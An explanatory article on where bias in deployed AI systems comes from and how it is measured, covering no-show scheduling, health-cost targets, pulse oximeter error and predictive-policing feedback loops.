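# Bias in deployed AI systems: where it comes from and how it is measured

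## What bias means once an AI system is in use

Bias in an AI system is, broadly, a systematic difference in how the system treats some people compared with others. A hiring tool may recommend men more often than women, or a diagnostic tool may miss a disease more often in one ethnic group. The way an organisation uses a model can produce unequal results even when the model has nothing wrong with it, though people tend to look for the cause in the algorithm or its training data. A model is a mathematical function that turns information about a person into a prediction. The *deployed system* includes the model, the score at which it raises a flag, the data it is given, the staff who read its output, and the decision that follows. The *provider* is the organisation that builds the AI or puts it on the market, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it in its own work.

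Medical scheduling can disadvantage a group of patients even when the predictions behind it are accurate. Clinics often use machine learning to predict which patients will miss their appointments, then put the likeliest absentees in overbooked slots or just after them. Double-booking keeps the doctor busy if one patient stays away, but if both arrive, one has to wait. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Samorani, Harris and colleagues, 2019) studied a large specialty clinic whose Black patients were more likely than its other patients to miss appointments. State-of-the-art scheduling methods made the Black patients in the data set wait about 30% longer. This figure appears to come from running the methods on clinic data, so it is an estimate rather than a measurement of actual waits. An accurate model gives higher no-show scores to a group that misses more appointments, so the schedule puts more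 of that group in the worse slots, and those who do turn up wait longer.

Other clinics have used the same kind of prediction to help high-risk patients attend, rather than overbooking their slots and making them wait longer. In 2022, schedulers at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, phoned a random selection of patients whose predicted risk of missing an appointment was at least 15%, and offered transport or a remote appointment to those who had trouble coming. Attendance improved, especially among Black patients, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023). A larger trial, with 59,994 high-risk patients over four weeks in 2024, tested adding an automated call to the usual text messages. *Automated Calls Added to SMS Reminders Reduce Missed Appointments* reports a no-show rate of 9.6% with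 the call and 11.3% without it.

Some no-show models predict poorly. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* tested one on 92,457 primary care patients. Given one missed and one kept appointment, the model ranked the missed one as riskier only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The overbooking problem would remain even with a much better model.

### Three meanings of the word

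In statistics, bias is error that tends in one direction. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contrasts it with random error, which balances out on average. A no-show model that overstates everybody's risk by five percentage points is biased in this sense, even if no group is worse off than another. Some bias is useful. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* (Emory and Grossman, 2026) points out that autocorrect works because it favours "the" over "teh".

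Bias can also mean a disparity between groups. Emory and Grossman cite a definition of this kind from the International Organization for Standardization: "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people or groups". One can find a disparity by comparing groups, without deciding what caused it or whether anyone is at fault. The 30% longer wait is bias in this sense.

Bias can also mean unlawful discrimination. US courts recognise two kinds. *Disparate treatment* is treating a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and *disparate impact* occurs when a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. Employment specialists call a substantially lower selection rate for such a group *adverse impact*, whether or not anyone intended it. Schwartz and colleagues found in 2022 that regulators and courts had no uniform way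 of measuring such discrimination. Federal appeal courts disagreed on whether a plaintiff must show that a disparity is practically as well as statistically significant.

The three concepts overlap less than one might expect. Emory and Grossman write that all discriminatory bias is necessarily statistical bias, which seems too strong if statistical bias means error. An overbooking system could predict every group's absences correctly and still impose longer waits on one of them. Disability law also separates the concepts. As Schwartz and colleagues explain, claims under the Americans with Disabilities Act often concern "screen out", where a person loses a job opportunity because a disability lowered their test score. An employer may owe that applicant an accommodation even if disabled applicants as a group score as well as everyone else, so an employer can break the law even when a comparison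 of group averages shows no disparity.

### Where bias enters

Researchers have classified the sources of bias in several partly overlapping ways. *Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) distinguishes three kinds. *Pre-existing* bias comes from social institutions and attitudes older than the system. *Technical* bias comes from the constraints of the technology and the choices of its designers. *Emergent* bias appears only in use, when the population or its values change or when the users differ from the people the designers had in mind.

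*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) identifies seven points in the life cycle of a machine learning system where harm can arise.

- *Historical bias* is present even in perfectly measured data, because the world that the data describe is unequal. Language models of an older type, trained on news and web text, associate "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men.
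- *Representation bias* arises when the training sample underrepresents some of the people on whom a deployer will use the system.
- *Measurement bias* arises when a *proxy*, a measured quantity standing in for one that nobody measures, fits some groups worse than others. If one factory site inspects its workers more strictly than another, it will record more errors for the same quality of work.
- *Aggregation bias* comes from fitting one model to groups for whom the same input means different things. Phrases that look aggressive in the Twitter posts of young people in Chicago may be a local rapper's lyrics.
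- *Learning bias* comes from modelling choices that widen gaps in performance. Shrinking a model to save computation tends to sacrifice what it learned about rare cases.
- *Evaluation bias* comes from testing on unrepresentative data. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks, so poor performance on them barely moved the score.
- *Deployment bias* is a mismatch between the problem a model was meant to solve and the use people make of it, as when courts use a tool for predicting reoffending to help set the length of a sentence.

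The NIST publication has only three categories, each of which can apply at more than one stage. *Systemic* bias results from institutional procedures that favour some groups, with or without conscious prejudice. *Human* bias covers the mental shortcuts of the individuals and teams who build a system or read its output. *Statistical and computational* bias covers unrepresentative samples and modelling errors. Schwartz and colleagues argue that remedies have concentrated on this last category and overlooked the other two, so NIST's recommended practices also cover governance and human factors.

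| Where bias enters | Friedman and Nissenbaum | Suresh and Guttag | Schwartz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society and its institutions | Pre-existing | Historical | Systemic |
| Choice and measurement of data | Pre-existing or technical | Representation, measurement | Statistical and computational, often with a systemic cause |
| Building and testing | Technical | Aggregation, learning, evaluation | Statistical and computational; human, in developers' choices |
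| Use | Emergent | Deployment | Human; statistical and computational when conditions change |

The terms in the top row match most clearly. Suresh and Guttag suggest that pre-existing bias can correspond to their historical bias, and NIST gives "historical" as another name for systemic bias. The terms in the lower rows match less closely. For example, if a city trains a model on its residents of thirty years ago and uses it today, Suresh and Guttag would classify the resulting errors as representation bias, because the sample no longer matches the population, while Friedman and Nissenbaum would call them emergent bias. NIST lists emergent bias among the statistical kinds and deployment bias among the human ones, although both appear once a system is in use.

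The overbooking case fits none of the seven labels exactly. The clinic uses the no-show model for its intended purpose, so strictly speaking there is no deployment bias. Historical bias comes closest, because patients without reliable internet or transport miss more appointments, and a schedule based on accurate predictions passes that disadvantage on. But that label leaves out the decision to overbook, which a clinic manager could change right away.

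Labels for different kinds of bias are useful when someone has to choose a remedy. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women more often than in men. She adds records of more women, and the model improves. A colleague finds that his hiring model rates women as less suitable than men, adds more women to his data, and sees no change. More data helped the medical model because it had lacked examples of women. It didn't help the hiring model because that model had learned from skewed human ratings, and the added ratings had the same skew.

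### Judging the model with its setting

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) argues that nobody can tell whether a model is fair by examining the model alone. Computer scientists habitually define a component by its inputs and outputs and ignore what surrounds it. This works well for accuracy, which can be defined over inputs and outputs, but fairness, on this argument, is a property of the social arrangement in which people use the component. The paper calls the central mistake the *framing trap*, the failure to model the whole system over which fairness is meant to hold. It also warns against moving a tool from one social setting to another as if nothing had changed, and against assuming that a mathematical formula can capture everything people mean by fairness. It adds that installing a tool changes the behaviour of the people around it, and that sometimes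 the best answer to a problem involves no new technology.

Suresh and Guttag write *f* for the learned model and *h* for whatever turns its prediction, together with outside information, into a real decision *d*. A test of *f* measures the model's predictions, not the decisions that affect people. In the simplest case, *h* is a *threshold*, a score above which the system flags a person. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, treats this decision rule as a separate step from the prediction. The distinction matters because a deployer can change the rule without changing the model.

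The overbooking study supports the argument rather well. Samorani and colleagues removed the racial gap in waiting times by changing what the schedule optimises. Their alternative minimises the waiting time of whichever racial group it expects to wait longest, and it cost about as much as the standard method. Methods that ignored race failed to achieve fairness and efficiency together. No audit of the prediction model alone could have found this remedy. (It does take explicit account of race, which could expose a clinic to a claim of disparate treatment. A cure for bias in one sense of the word may raise a question about bias in another.)

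A workable minimum for an audit seems to be the decision that follows from the system's output and the people that decision affects. How much more to include is a fair concern, because every setting sits inside a larger one, and an auditor who has to model all of society will never finish.

### The basic measurements

Most measurements of bias in working systems come from a table of counts. The table below is an invented example in which a clinic has two groups of 1,000 patients each, and a model flags the patients it predicts will miss their appointment.

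| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and missed the appointment | 240 | 120 |
| Flagged, but attended | 160 | 80 |
| Not flagged, but missed the appointment | 60 | 30 |
| Not flagged, and attended | 540 | 770 |

The *base rate* is the share of a group that actually has the outcome. In group A, 300 of 1,000 patients miss their appointment, so the base rate is 30%, compared with 15% in group B.

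The *false positive rate* is the share of actual negatives that the system wrongly flags. In group A, the model flags 160 of the 700 patients who attend, or 22.9%. In group B, it flags 80 of 850, or 9.4%. The *false negative rate* is the share of actual positives that the system misses. The model misses 60 of 300 in group A and 30 of 150 in group B, which is 20% in both.

*Precision*, also called positive predictive value or PPV, is the share of flagged patients who miss their appointment. In group A, 240 of the 400 flagged patients do, and in group B, 120 of the 200 do, so precision is 60% in both groups.

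The *selection rate* is the share of a group that receives the favourable result. Which result is favourable depends on what the flag leads to. If flagged patients are put into overbooked slots, the favourable result is to avoid the flag, and the selection rates are 60% for group A and 80% for group B. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, which gives group A 0.75. US agencies that enforce employment law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the *four-fifths rule*. A clinic is not an employer, but by the same threshold there is evidence of adverse impact on group A. If flagged patients get a helpful telephone call instead, the selection rates become 40% and 20%, and group B's impact ratio is 0.5. The adverse impact then falls on group B, although the counts in the table are the same.

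A model's risk scores are *calibrated* if, among the people given a risk of 30%, about 30% turn out to have the outcome, and likewise at every other score. A model can be right on average and still be poorly calibrated. In the 92,457-patient test, the average predicted risk almost matched the actual rate of absence, but the calibration slope, which should be 1, was 0.41, meaning that the high predictions were too high and the low ones too low. For Black patients, the average prediction was, if anything, slightly below their actual rate.

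One fairness criterion, *statistical parity*, requires equal selection rates across groups. Another, *equalized odds*, requires equal false positive and false negative rates. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns against comparing a single fairness metric with a fixed cut-off like four-fifths, partly because small groups produce false alarms. Auditors therefore also test for statistical significance.

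### Why the measurements conflict

In the invented clinic, precision is equal across groups and so is the false negative rate, but the false positive rate is more than twice as high in group A. No adjustment could have equalised all three. To see why, write *p* for the base rate and FNR and FPR for the false negative and false positive rates. The system correctly flags a share *p* × (1−FNR) of the whole group. Precision fixes how many wrong flags come with each correct one, namely (1−PPV)/PPV. Multiplying the two gives the wrongly flagged as a share of the group, and dividing by 1−*p* turns that into a share of the true negatives:

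FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

With PPV at 0.6 and FNR at 0.2, the last two factors are the same for both groups. Only *p*/(1−*p*) differs. A base rate of 30% gives a false positive rate of 22.9%, and a base rate of 15% gives 9.4%. The rates could be equal only if the base rates were equal or if the system made no false positives at all. (A system that caught nobody would also qualify, for what that is worth.)

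Chouldechova set out this relation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups among people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups among people who do not. All three can hold only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

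If the clinic's manager insists on equal false positive and false negative rates, and brings group B to group A's 22.9% and 20%, precision in group B falls from 60% to about 38%. The manager might instead want the labels to mean the same thing in both groups. The chance that an unflagged patient misses the appointment is now 10% in group A and less than 4% in group B. To raise group B's figure to 10% while keeping its precision at 60%, the clinic would have to flag only 100 of the group's 1,000 patients. Of those, 60 would miss their appointments, as would 90 of the 900 unflagged patients. The false negative rate in group B would then be 60%, three times that of group A.

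These results bear on the best-known dispute in the field, which concerns COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In Baumann's summary, a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labelled high-risk. Suresh and Guttag attribute the gap to measurement, because the tool uses arrests as a proxy for crime and the police watch minority communities more closely. They may well be right, but the gap in false positive rates can't establish this, since any imperfect tool with equal precision and equal false negative rates would show such a gap wherever recorded base rates differ. The formula doesn't show that the tool is unbiased either. Its *p* is the recorded rate, which is itself biased if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct. Deciding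 between these explanations requires evidence about how the records were produced.

### Choosing a metric by use

If no system can satisfy every metric, somebody has to choose among them, and it is sensible to start with what happens to a person who is flagged. When a flag brings a burden, the people with the strongest complaint are those who were flagged wrongly, so the relevant measure is the false positive rate. In the invented clinic, overbooking puts 22.9% of group A's reliable patients into bad slots, compared with 9.4% of group B's. If the flag instead brings help, such as a reminder call, the strongest complaint belongs to people who needed help and didn't get it. The false negative rate, which measures how often such people are missed, is 20% in both groups. So the same model with the same threshold treats the groups equally when used for reminder calls but not when used for overbooking,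 judged by the measure that suits each use.

Calibration and precision within each group matter more when a professional weighs the score against other information, because a doctor or judge who sees "high risk" needs it to mean the same thing for every group. Selection rates are useful when nobody knows the true outcome, as with job applicants the employer didn't hire. They don't measure error, though. In the reminder-call example, the impact ratio of 0.5 reflects only that fewer patients in group B were likely to miss their appointments.

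The meaning of "positive" also needs checking. In Suresh and Guttag's loan example, a positive is an approval, so a false negative is a creditworthy applicant whom the lender turns away and a false positive is a loan that goes bad. Applicants worry about false negatives, while lenders worry about false positives. Police may likewise want few false negatives from a tool that predicts crime, while residents of the neighbourhoods they patrol want few false positives. Suresh and Guttag propose that specialists and the affected population choose the metric together, which makes the disagreement explicit before the system goes live but doesn't resolve it. Some deployers can measure the harm directly. A clinic that logs arrival and consultation times can compare how long each group waits, so it has little need for an error rate as a proxy.

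## How targets, records and feedback put bias into the data

The error rates in the clinic example compare a prediction with what the clinic recorded, so they are only as accurate as that record. It is easy to record a missed appointment but much harder to observe how ill somebody is or how well an applicant would do a job, and developers usually train on whatever their databases already hold. Bias can enter when somebody chooses what to predict, when an instrument measures it, when the data leaves some people out, when annotators label examples, and when a system's own results become training data.

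### Choosing the target

The *target* is the recorded quantity that a model learns to predict. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan and Coston, 2023) contrasts what people have in mind when they make a decision, such as disease status or future job performance, with the labels available in existing datasets. Researchers often call those labels "ground truth" and judge a model by how well it predicts them.

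For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and health care about how they pick a target. The interviewees mostly started from the data they had and adjusted the target until it was usable, whereas the textbook procedure is to define a concept, design a measure of it and then collect data. Several had firm standards for accuracy. One continued a project only if the model scored at least 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They were more flexible about *validity*, which is whether the target captures what they care about. The researchers suggest that the interviewees treated accuracy more strictly because it is expressed as a single number.

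One interviewee wanted to predict complications of diabetes and started with heart disease, but switched to kidney function because heart disease was hard to predict. Kidney function was closely related to the biomarkers the model used as inputs, which made high accuracy easier to reach but less informative. The project was a demonstration of a method, and the interviewee would have worried more about this in a clinic. Another interviewee, asked about using length of hospital stay as a measure of illness, pointed out that staffing and crowding can keep people in an emergency department for hours regardless of how sick they are. The interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks, so the study can't show how common these problems are. But if a project has a fixed cut-off for accuracy and none for validity, a target that is easy to predict is more likely to be chosen than one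 that measures the right thing.

### Health cost in place of health need

The best-documented case of a wrong target comes from US hospitals. Many run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. Such tools score roughly 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates.

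Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied one widely used tool at a large academic hospital. They had its inputs, scores and target, along with the patients' later health records, a combination that outside researchers rarely get. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. The tool used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the next. The hospital treated the predicted cost as a score of health need. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

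The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was also 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The gap in health therefore wasn't just due to how doctors record diagnoses. Based on earlier medical research, these differences in blood pressure and HbA1c imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30% respectively.

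The explanation is how much the hospital and insurers spent. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year to treat than White patients. Less was spent on their inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and more on their emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage can't be the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss transport, competing demands from work and child care, distrust of the health system and doctors' own attitudes as possible causes, but their data don't separate them.

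A better model would not have helped, as an invented example shows. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 per chronic condition on one group of patients and $1,600 on another. A perfectly accurate prediction of $8,000 means four conditions for a patient in the first group and five for a patient in the second. Both predictions are correct, so more data and better algorithms can't remove the gap in illness.

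### Why ordinary validation missed it

Developers usually validate a tool like this by comparing predicted costs with actual costs, and this tool did well on that test. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The scores were therefore close to calibrated for both groups, and a developer could not have told from the small discrepancy that the tool was underrating Black patients' need for care. The Society of Actuaries also used cost prediction as its measure when it evaluated ten widely used tools, including this one.

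Selection rates would have misled an auditor here. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold, so their selection rate was about 1.6 times that of White patients. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have found an impact ratio of roughly 0.63 for White patients and concluded that any adverse impact fell on them. But Black patients in the sample were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients. To find the problem, an auditor needed a measure of health that the developer hadn't used as the target.

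### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the target. They tested each on patients held back from training and looked at the 3% with the highest scores.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
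| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The new group accounted for a smaller share of total spending, which matters only if the programme's purpose is to target spending. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that this is mostly not its purpose, because care management works by preventing sudden deteriorations and doesn't reduce costs overall.

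The 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what a new target achieves than a larger figure often quoted from the same study. That figure, a rise in the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5% if the bias were removed, comes from a simulation rather than a retrained model. The researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The 26.7% may still be too low, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before anyone can count it, and Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits than White patients despite being sicker.

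The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the rest of the tool unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They tested this on existing data before any rollout, so the result doesn't show how enrolment changed in practice. The remedy is still attractive because, unlike the fairer overbooking schedule, it didn't require data on anybody's race.

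### Instruments that measure some people less well

Developers can choose a sensible target and still have a poor record of it. A pulse oximeter clips onto a fingertip and estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying by shining two wavelengths of light through the tissue. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* describes experiments on live pigs that show one source of error. In pigmented skin, the absorption of red light changed less as oxygen levels changed, so the device's output also responded less.

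*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five oximeter models that England's National Health Service had given to covid patients for use at home. The study compared their readings with arterial blood samples from 903 intensive care patients, and measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer instead of relying on recorded ethnicity. On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin than for those with lighter skin.

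The service's guidance told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below, and even a small shift in readings near a cut-off can move many people across it. Martin and colleagues examined cases where the blood sample showed an oxygen level of 92% or lower. Depending on the device, the oximeter gave a falsely reassuring reading of more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of these cases for patients with lighter skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for patients with darker skin. False alarms became less common as skin tone darkened. The patients were critically ill and on ventilators, so the rates may differ for people at home.

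Earlier work in hospitals found errors in the same direction. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, cites a study in which 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of White patients with oximeter readings between 92% and 96% had a true oxygen level below 88%. The systematic review *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* concludes that undetected low oxygen is likely more common among Black patients, but finds too few comparable studies to say firmly how it affects their treatment and recovery.

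Oximeter readings also go into hospital databases, and from there into models. In *Bias in vital signs*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) trained models to tell Black from White patients in US intensive care records, using only vital signs. With heart rate, breathing rate and oximeter readings, their best-tuned model scored 0.72 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. When they replaced the oximeter readings with oxygen levels from arterial blood, it scored 0.60. The oximeter readings therefore contain information about race that the blood measurements mostly lack, and deleting the race column doesn't remove it. If a developer uses a low oximeter reading as the target, the model will learn to predict the device's errors along with the patient's condition. Testing the model against more oximeter readings wouldn't reveal those errors, for the same reason that testing the hospital tool against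 costs didn't reveal its bias.

### Who gets into the data

Small groups often drop out of a dataset before training begins. Velichkovska and colleagues excluded Asian American and Native American patients because they had usable records for only 177 and 84 of them, respectively. White patients accounted for 85% of the 10,763 patient stays that remained. The exclusion is defensible in a research study, but a hospital that deploys a model will still have to treat patients from these groups. In *Ethnic disparities in publicly-available pulse oximetry databases*, Sinaki found ethnic disparities in the populations of 12 public databases of the kind engineers use to develop oximeters and their algorithms. The people whom oximeters measure least accurately may therefore also be scarce in the data engineers need to improve the devices.

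Developers sometimes narrow the data on purpose to make a problem manageable. De Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola (2026), in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development*, studied four AI projects at a Brazilian software company and gathered accounts from 25 of the people involved. Some described training on images with plain backgrounds chosen to contrast with a person's clothing and skin, or converting pictures to black and white. They knew this could cause trouble later, but it looked like a minor technical decision at the time, and the prototype worked.

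Overall accuracy can hide the consequences, as it did with the face benchmarks. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) conducted 26 interviews with practitioners, one of whom described how a model can reach 90% accuracy while misclassifying an entire class. Some participants at first confused fairness with accuracy, and projects frequently put fairness behind model performance, deadlines and missing features, which may partly explain why teams don't look beyond overall accuracy.

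A subtler sampling problem, known as *selective labels*, arises when outcomes are observed only for people who received a certain decision. One data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues was building a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease in a general clinic. The model predicted test results well, but doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked ill, and the clinic wanted to use the model on every patient. The accuracy figures didn't reveal the problem, and the interviewee noticed it only by asking how patients had come to be in the dataset. The team found no workaround and abandoned the project. Selective labels also make a finished system hard to evaluate.

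### Labels that people assign

For some tasks, such as judging whether an online comment is toxic, there is no outcome to look up, so developers ask people to label examples. That judgment depends on who wrote the comment and to whom. Sap and colleagues, in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), examined several widely used datasets of tweets and found that tweets with features of African American English tended to be rated more toxic. Models trained on these datasets were also more likely to label tweets in that dialect as offensive. In an experiment, the researchers found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told its likely dialect.

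The experiment changed the labelling task but not the tweets, so at least part of the disparity must come from what annotators knew and assumed. More labels made under the old instructions would therefore help no more than the extra ratings did in Suresh and Guttag's hiring example. The experiment doesn't show which label is correct for any particular tweet, and reasonable people may disagree about that.

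Some developers check their labels closely. Guerdan and colleagues describe an essay-scoring team that printed student essays and asked former teachers on its staff to explain why someone had given each label. Another data scientist went through 20 to 30 rounds of revision with a vet to define animal diseases from clinical notes, and accepted that about 10% of cases would remain mislabelled. That might be good enough for the purpose, but a developer working with data about people would want to know which groups the errors affect. If one group makes up a tenth of the records, all of its labels could be wrong when the overall error rate is 10%.

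### When a system's results become its data

Bias can also arise when a system retrains on data that its own recommendations helped to produce, as many systems do. In predictive policing, software uses past crime records to suggest where to send patrols. Officers then record the crimes they come across, and those records go into the next forecast. Crimes in places without a patrol may never enter the data.

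Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyse this process with an urn model from probability theory. The urn holds a red ball for every crime on record in district A and a black ball for every crime on record in district B. Each morning the police draw a ball at random, send their one officer to the matching district, and put the ball back. They add another ball of the same colour only if the officer discovers a crime. They learn nothing that day about the other district.

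Suppose first that both districts have the same crime rate, but the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones because police used to spend more time in A. New data does not correct this imbalance over time. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value drawn from a probability distribution (a beta distribution with parameters 60 and 40) whose average is 60%. The true crime rate does not affect where it settles. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split between the districts is equally likely.

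When the rates differ, the result is more extreme. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance in B. Their goal is to patrol in proportion to crime, which would give B 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4%. In the urn model, every patrol eventually goes to B instead, with probability 1.

The reason is that the difference in crime rates counts again at every update. If B receives a share *s* of patrols, its expected share of newly recorded crime is

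11s / (11s + 10(1 − s))

So the ratio of B's records to A's is 1.1 times the ratio of B's patrols to A's. The table below shows a simplified version in which the police have 1,000 patrols per round and allocate them using only the previous round's records.

| Updates so far | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes recorded in A | Crimes recorded in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
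| 1 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 10 | 278 | 722 | 28 | 79 |
| 20 | 129 | 871 | 13 | 96 |
| 50 | 8 | 992 | 1 | 109 |

After one update, the allocation happens to be right. The police then treat the new records as if they had patrolled both districts equally, and apply the same factor of 1.1 again. By the twentieth update, B appears in the records to have about seven times as much crime as A, although it still has only 10% more.

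The original urn changes far more slowly because it keeps all old records. If it starts with 100 balls of each colour, average growth rates imply that B's share will reach only about 56% after some 2,000 more recorded crimes, which would take more than 50 years with one patrol a day. At that speed, a true result about where the process ends up can have little practical bearing. However, real software tends to discard old data, which speeds up the loop.

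Ensign and colleagues tried a faster and more realistic case with data from Oakland, California, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing per day. Their starting counts came from past police records, and their "true" rates were estimates of drug use based on public health surveys. They put the true rate at 3.69 incidents a day in the area with the most records and 2.82 in the area with the second most, so the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols. Within 1,000 simulated days, it was receiving essentially all of them.

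### Correcting for where patrols went

The police can correct for this by accounting for how likely they were to observe each crime. In the table, dividing recorded crimes by patrols gives about 10% for A and 11% for B in every row, apart from rounding. Equivalently, the police can weight each record by one divided by the chance that a patrol was there to make it. Survey statisticians use the same method, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, when they have sampled some people more heavily than others.

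Ensign and colleagues use a version that discards records at random. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patrols go to B and 100 go to A, and officers record 99 crimes in B and 10 in A. The police discard 90% of the records from B and 10% of those from A, which leaves an average of 9.9 from B and 9 from A. This ratio of 11 to 10 matches the ratio of crimes recorded per patrol. The police don't need to know how the forecasting software works, because they only filter what goes into it.

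The researchers also tested the filter in a simulation of PredPol, a commercial system used in Los Angeles and elsewhere, retraining the model every day on the previous 180 days of records. Without the filter, PredPol's allocations varied widely between one-year runs and didn't settle near the correct split. Adding the filter made them fluctuate around the correct values, though they were still quite noisy. Some noise is unavoidable when a district gets few patrols, because its estimate depends on very few visits. The filter has nothing to reweight in a district that gets no patrols.

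Residents' own reports to the police weaken the loop, because people can call about a crime whether or not a patrol is nearby. If reports and discoveries count equally and both follow the true rates, the equation that Ensign and colleagues derive gives B 53.6% of patrols in the 10%-and-11% example, barely more than the correct 52.4%. For the two busiest Oakland areas, it gives the first about 60% instead of 56.7%. So the dramatic result, with every patrol in one district, depends on a system that learns only from what officers discover. Drug offences probably come closer to that condition than burglaries, which victims have reason to report. (In the PredPol simulations, even a large number of reports didn't remove the problem.)

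### Assumptions and field evidence

The urn model assumes that crime rates stay fixed, so patrols never deter anyone or push crime into the next district. It also assumes that the software uses only each district's count of crimes, and that an officer who visits a district discovers crime there at the true rate. The remedy relies on this last assumption, which is generous to the police. If officers in B stop and search more people per patrol than officers in A, B will have more recorded crimes per patrol even if people in both districts behave the same way, and dividing by patrols won't correct for that. Ensign and colleagues accept that their solution might fail under such conditions. To use it, a department would also have to log where its patrols went and keep discovered crimes separate from reported ones.

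The evidence for a runaway feedback loop comes mainly from simulation. Before the urn analysis, Lum and Isaac had simulated PredPol on the Oakland data and found that it kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods. The data do show how far police records can diverge from estimated behaviour. Police had recorded 609 incidents in the busiest area and 7 in another area that Ensign and colleagues picked at random, a ratio of 87 to 1, while estimated drug use differed by a factor of only 1.6. Drug use isn't the same as the offences police record, so some of that gap may reflect a real difference in offences. But the gap existed before any software made a forecast, so it is stronger evidence about the records a system would start from than about how the system would change them.

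In a Los Angeles field experiment, reported in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler compared arrests under algorithmic forecasts with arrests under analysts' forecasts. They found no significant difference in the proportion of arrests from each racial and ethnic group. However, Mohler had helped to develop PredPol, and the existing police practice used for comparison may have its own bias. The experiment also doesn't settle whether records drift over years of retraining.

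The same reasoning applies wherever a decision determines what an organisation can observe. An employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them, and a lender sees repayment only on loans it has made. *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) argues that hiring tools trained on past decisions create runaway loops of this kind, but it argues by analogy and does not measure a loop in a working hiring system. A deployer could measure one by making a small share of decisions at random. In the urn model with equal crime rates, an officer who chose a district by coin toss each day would eventually learn that the two districts' rates were the same.

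## How the place of use changes a system's errors

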